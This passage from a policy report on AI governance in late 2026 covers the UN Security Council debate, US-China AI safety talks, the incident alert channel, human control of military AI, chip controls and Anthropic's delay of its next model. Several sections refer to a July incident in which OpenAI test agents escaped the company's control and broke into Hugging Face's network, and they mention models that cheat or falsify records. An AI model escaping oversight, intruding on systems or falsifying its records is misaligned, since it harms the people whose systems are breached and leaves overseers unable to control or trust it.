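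The other G20 members could go ahead without the United States, as they did in November 2025, when they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg while Washington boycotted the summit. But an agreement on AI testing without the United States would leave out the government with authority over OpenAI and Anthropic. The London think tank Chatham House argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of both the United States and China. Britain could start with incident reporting, which all four briefers supported and the two powers were already discussing.

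The Council's ten elected members received much less attention in reports of the meeting. Two of them, Pakistan and Greece, had raised concerns at the Council's debate a year earlier. Pakistan warned that AI could make it easier to start wars and leave less time for diplomacy, and Greece wanted the Council to take on AI as it had once taken on nuclear weapons. None of the ten is home to a leading AI company, so they have little control over how the technology is developed. But even if all five permanent members agree on a resolution, it needs the votes of at least four elected members to pass.

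The table compares the positions of the permanent members and the briefers.

| | What they wanted or would accept | Who would run it | Would it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Sharing of best practices | National governments | No |
| **China** | A global framework with broad support | Governments, mainly through the UN | Unclear |
| **Russia** | Human control and talks by consensus | Each state | Only under national law |
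| **France** | Common rules and a global mechanism | Countries working within the UN | Unclear |
| **Britain** | Common standards, transparency and access | G20 governments | Politically, not legally |
| **Bengio** | Licences, insurance and incident reports | Independent experts and an unnamed licensing authority | Yes |
| **Altman** | Common standards, incident reports and secure channels | Governments working with companies | Unclear |
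| **Amodei** | A bioweapons ban, common tests and verification | States | The ban would; the rest is unclear |
| **Delangue** | Shared agent traces and more open-source AI | Companies, with outsiders checking | Yes, for the traces |

### What the Council could still do

The meeting was a briefing and seems to have produced no resolution or presidential statement. The news reports and the Center on International Cooperation's October account mention neither. The Council's president issues a presidential statement in the Council's name after all 15 members accept the text. It needs no vote, but any member, permanent or elected, can block it.

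A Council statement can be hard to agree on even when the subject is familiar. On 11 September the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks, partly over new language on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). A statement on frontier AI would have had to satisfy both Barrot and Kratsios, and would probably have said very little.

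The American veto rules out a binding resolution on licensing or a global regulator while Washington holds its position. Russia could also veto a resolution that took decisions away from states, and China might object to one that gave inspectors access to its companies. A permanent member can let a resolution pass by abstaining, but the United States seems very unlikely to do that for limits on its own leading industry.

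A narrower resolution might survive. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004, requires every state to use its own laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council could likewise require states to prevent such groups from using AI to make biological weapons. In 2025 Trump had offered American AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, Fu wanted a crackdown on terrorists' use of AI, and Russia wants states to set their own controls. Amodei had chosen action against biological weapons as his example of something every country could support.

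Such a resolution would do almost nothing about loss of control, since no terrorist was directing the agents in July. It could still help indirectly. To enforce it, governments would need to hire people to find out which models can help someone make a weapon, and those people could later test for other dangers. This is only a possibility, since none of the reports mentions a draft resolution.

The veto does not prevent the Council from holding debates, and it held another open debate on 24 November. Guterres told members that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, and that AI companies should face the same standard, Xinhua reported. Bengio had used the same three industries to argue for licensing. Fu again asked members to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology and warned them against stretching national security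 too far, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). In September, Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, had told the Associated Press that the UN was not in the driver's seat on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

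## What governments and companies did from late September to early December

Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington on 23 September, as the Security Council discussed AI. A week earlier, Guterres had asked the leading AI countries for contact, an exchange of information and some common guardrails. By early December, the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and American officials expected to compare testing methods with their Chinese counterparts. Trump had also spoken of "minimum guardrails", though he said he and Xi had not defined them.

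### Xi's visit to Washington

The two governments had already begun what Guterres was asking for. Trump and Xi had agreed to new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but almost no further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

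Former officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument doesn't depend on trusting China. Beijing can hope to learn the same things about the United States, so both sides have reason to attend but say as little as possible.

The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, who placed the dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". Trade officials already meet regularly, which makes it easier to keep AI on the agenda, but either government could hold up the AI talks to win concessions on tariffs.

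Trump lowered expectations on the morning of 24 September, writing that AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). However, China's ambassador had asked the Security Council for better regulation a day earlier, and in China's account of the Washington talks, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). China may well still have shared Trump's reluctance to slow development.

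The leaders finished their talks without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. Each government instead published its own statement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". A day later, China's State Council used almost the same words, but wrote "AI" throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are so alike that officials must have negotiated them.

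The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's statement did not use the term, and neither did its account of the leaders' next meeting in November. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether an "SI incident" includes a mishap with an ordinary model. Officials can clear this up quickly, but they need to do it before someone has to send a warning.

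CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. These steps were real progress on contact, one part of what Guterres had requested eight days before Xi's talks with Trump. He could have expected to get that part, since American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met.

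### What a warning could achieve

The incident channel is most useful when a government cannot tell an accident from an attack. Suppose the agents OpenAI lost track of in July had broken into a Chinese hospital's network instead of Hugging Face's. Chinese investigators would have traced the intrusion to American computers and might have suspected the NSA. The US government could have used the channel to explain promptly that a company's test had gone wrong and to tell the hospital how to shut the agents out.

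Washington could have sent that message only if it had known what had happened. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's own security alert. The speed of a hotline between governments therefore depends on how quickly companies report to them. China would also have had to believe the explanation, and a real spy agency might give the same one. Technical records could help show whether it was true, but they might also reveal how the model works or which flaws it had used.

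Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the administration's most visible spokesman on these talks, wants a channel through which each side can promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The threshold for sending an alert is harder to settle than the staffing. If it is low, officials will receive many reports of minor faults and may stop paying attention. If it is high, a case like the July attack might not qualify, because the damage was modest even though the behaviour was alarming.

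Governments also have a motive to keep quiet, because warning a rival would reveal that a leading company has lost control of its models, and perhaps where its security is weak. Kelly and colleagues argued that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Regular contact would help, because officials who have already exchanged a few minor reports have less to fear from sending a serious one.

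Bessent described a wider agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. But he expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings.

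This would partly meet Guterres's request for an exchange of information. It also fits Kratsios's position at the Security Council, where he accepted the sharing of best practices but rejected global governance. Methods are easier to share than results, because an American official could explain how to test whether a model falsifies its records without disclosing which American models do so. Some tests are still too sensitive to share. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, for example, contains much of what a weapon-maker would want to know.

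If the exchange works, it could make a later agreement easier. Guterres had asked governments to decide when more powerful systems need stronger safeguards, and two countries cannot set a shared threshold for that if they measure danger differently. But Bessent did not promise a threshold or any obligation to act on a bad test result.

### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Trump told NBC afterwards that both men had a strong interest in AI and thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

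This was the closest Trump had come to Guterres's request for common guardrails. Eight weeks earlier he had wanted to leave things as they were. But the guardrails were undefined and so restrained nobody, and China's account does not confirm that there was an agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes only to Xi the calls for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations in general, so its omission of guardrails is unlikely to be a matter of style. Beijing may have regarded Trump's phrase as a summary of a friendly conversation.

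Xinhua also does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, which was due to meet again that month. Bessent had said only that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. On 23 November, after the leaders had returned home, the Washington think tank Brookings held an online discussion titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

Trump's emphasis was different when he spoke to the other leaders in Shenzhen. He told them that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His two statements are consistent if the guardrails are few, apply mainly to governments, and involve no international body. An incident channel would meet those conditions, but a limit on how fast companies may improve their models would not.

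### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made a more specific claim the next day, telling the American business channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments keep to it, the agreement would go beyond the understanding between Xi and Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons.

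It is hard to say how far beyond the agreement goes, because Bessent described it in more than one way. He first referred to "any" military decision, then said AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and later said that no major military operation should be launched without a human. The broad version would forbid a drone to pick its own target, while the narrow one might allow it as long as a general had ordered the offensive.

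"Involved" is also a vague word. It covers both an officer who studies the evidence for an hour and one who has four seconds to approve a computer's recommendation. Outsiders would struggle to tell these cases apart by inspecting the weapon. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

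The two presidents' unpublished understanding, which a Treasury Secretary described on television, falls far short of the binding ban on autonomous weapons that Guterres wanted by the end of 2026. It binds no other country, and either leader can interpret it as he likes. It may still be useful, because military planners in both countries can now cite a public statement if someone proposes to leave a major strike to a machine.

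A rule that keeps people in the chain of military command does little about the danger that OpenAI's agents had illustrated. The agents were civilian software in a test, and no commander had given them a weapon or an order. The rule could limit the harm from a misaligned model that an army has adopted, but it would not apply to one that escapes from a company.

### Competition over chips

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, remained the best one Chinese buyers could get with a licence. He said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind.

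The restrictions serve Trump's aim of staying ahead. They might also make it safer for the United States to slow down, since a rival without enough chips would need longer to catch up. But every restriction gives China another reason to build a separate chip industry, which would make verification harder. Chinese officials will also find it harder to believe that American safety proposals are about safety when the chip controls arrive in the same week.

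Bessent argued that competition had nothing to do with the understanding on military AI, and that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He is right that rivals can cooperate on a narrow danger while competing on everything else. His argument about the lead is less reassuring, because if each government believes that being ahead is its best protection, each has a reason to hurry, which is the race to the bottom Guterres had described.

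The chip dispute was still unresolved when Trump and Xi left Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Tariff cuts and a trade truce were also undecided, and the two leaders were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### How far Trump moved

Trump's statements that autumn can look like a steady conversion from "hoax" to "guardrails". The dates show something less tidy.

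| Date in 2026 | What Trump said or did | Tone or policy? |
|---|---|---|
| **13 September** | Warned against slowing AI, but did not oppose some guardrails | Tone |
| **14 September** | Called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax | Tone |
| **24 September** | Said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" | Tone |
| **25 September** | Agreed with Xi on a dialogue and an incident channel | Policy |
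| **4 October** | Announced a "Super Intelligence Force" | A new body, with effects still to be seen |
| **Early November** | Said "I don't mind guardrails" | Tone |
| **16 November** | His administration tightened chip controls on China | Policy |
| **19 November** | Spoke of "minimum guardrails" and opposed "robust regulation" | Tone |

On 13 September, a day before the hoax posts, Trump was already "not against some guardrails", in the words of a headline from the American broadcaster NPR. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported that he also complained of "negative forces" who predicted things that would not happen. His openness in November was therefore a return to an earlier position.

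In October, the Washington Examiner reported that Trump had announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The choice of Clayton suggests that Trump sees AI largely as a matter of national security, as he did in June when he assigned the director of the NSA to decide which models his order covered. An intelligence chief is well placed to judge foreign hacking and Chinese progress, but has less obvious expertise in why an American company's training methods produce agents that cheat. A task force can bring agencies together and recommend rules, but it does not by itself place any new duty on a company.

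In early November, an interviewer from the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Trump whether the United States should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China. He replied that the dangers were manageable and that he would work with Democrats on safeguards, but that guardrails must not leave the United States a distant second to China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

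Calling the risk "manageable" implied that it was real, whereas Trump had earlier called it a "hoax". This was the largest change in what he said about the risk itself, and it brought him close to Vance, who had talked in September of regulating AI smartly while competing with China. The offer to Democrats could also matter in practice, because the voluntary framework rests on an executive order and only Congress can pass a lasting national law on frontier AI. But Trump did not specify which safeguards he had in mind, so it was unclear whether he meant licences, tests or a slight expansion of existing measures.

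On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. About ten days earlier, he had said he didn't mind guardrails. He may have meant that he would accept American safeguards of his own choosing but not foreign rules. That would be consistent with his speech to the General Assembly, but it would not answer Guterres's main objection that no country could contain the risk alone.

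By then, policy had changed mostly in relations with China. Since the summer, Washington had gained a dialogue, a promised alert channel and an understanding on military decisions. The autumn's friendlier words had not led to a published requirement that American companies make their models safer.

### A summit without a date

In September Guterres had suggested holding an AI summit at the "right moment". By early December it had not taken place, and he had less than four weeks left in office. On 24 November he appealed to the Security Council for a multilateral framework with independent oversight, which would be a larger achievement than a summit and would probably require several summits.

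Governments can take up AI at other upcoming meetings, though none quite matches the one Guterres described. The G20 in Miami brings together the most influential leaders, but its host, Trump, recently rejected robust regulation. Britain has promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The UN's Global Dialogue meets again that May and includes companies and scientists, as Guterres wanted, but it cannot produce commitments, and heads of government are not obliged to attend.

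The next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027 and will have to decide how much effort to devote to AI risk. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a candidate. The United States and China therefore have a say over the person who will be urging them to cooperate. A candidate who campaigned for binding limits on AI would have risked an American veto, so a cautious record on AI before the appointment may be a poor guide to what the person will do afterwards.

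### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay was a small test of Guterres's warning about isolated pauses.

In September Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators but had not promised to slow down on its own. Now it was delaying on its own, which partly answers the charge that Amodei wanted restraint only if his competitors shared it. But the delay was six weeks, much less than the extra year or two of alignment work that he had written could greatly reduce the risk.

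Amodei also announced that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He said that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

Holding back a release keeps a model away from criminals but does nothing about agents that misbehave inside the company, as OpenAI's did. The 14-day wait is aimed more directly at recursive self-improvement. If each model helps to build its successor, the wait adds two weeks to every round and gives staff time to examine the new model before they rely on it. Those two weeks will matter more if the rounds become shorter, and less if the important faults take months to find.

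In December, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much the six-week training delay would postpone the first appearance of dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was 2 to 3 days.

The figure can be that low because a rival may reach the same capability soon after Anthropic would have. Suppose Anthropic would have reached some dangerous capability on day 100, and a rival on day 103. If Anthropic loses 42 days, the rival gets there first and the world gains three days. If the rival was already ahead, the world gains nothing. Anthropic's delay would postpone the capability by the full six weeks only if every competitor were at least six weeks behind.

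Anthropic may not lose the full 42 days either. Its smaller-scale research continues, so the run that starts in January can use ideas that researchers find in December. Any estimate of the delay's effect requires assumptions about how closely rivals follow and how much progress depends on large training runs, which are both hard to measure from outside. The estimate is therefore more useful as a rough indication of scale than as an exact number of days. Even if it is five times too low, the postponement is about two weeks at most.

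The figure leaves out some benefits the delay could have. Six weeks of work on security might stop someone from stealing the next model, and better alignment might prevent an accident with it, even if a rival reaches the same abilities on schedule. Those benefits depend on how Anthropic uses the time, and would be largely limited to its own models unless it shares what it learns.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm the delay. A company can postpone a training run because the software isn't ready or the chips are late, and then call it caution. Evaluators with the access that Amodei promised in September could check whether a large run had started and what the safety teams did in the meantime. They would find it harder to show what Anthropic would have done otherwise.

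No rival appears to have announced a matching delay by 5 December. Five days is little time to rearrange a training schedule, and OpenAI had already halted some of its own training independently after the July attack. But Altman and Musk had endorsed pacing within a day or so of Amodei's first essay, when agreeing required nothing of them.
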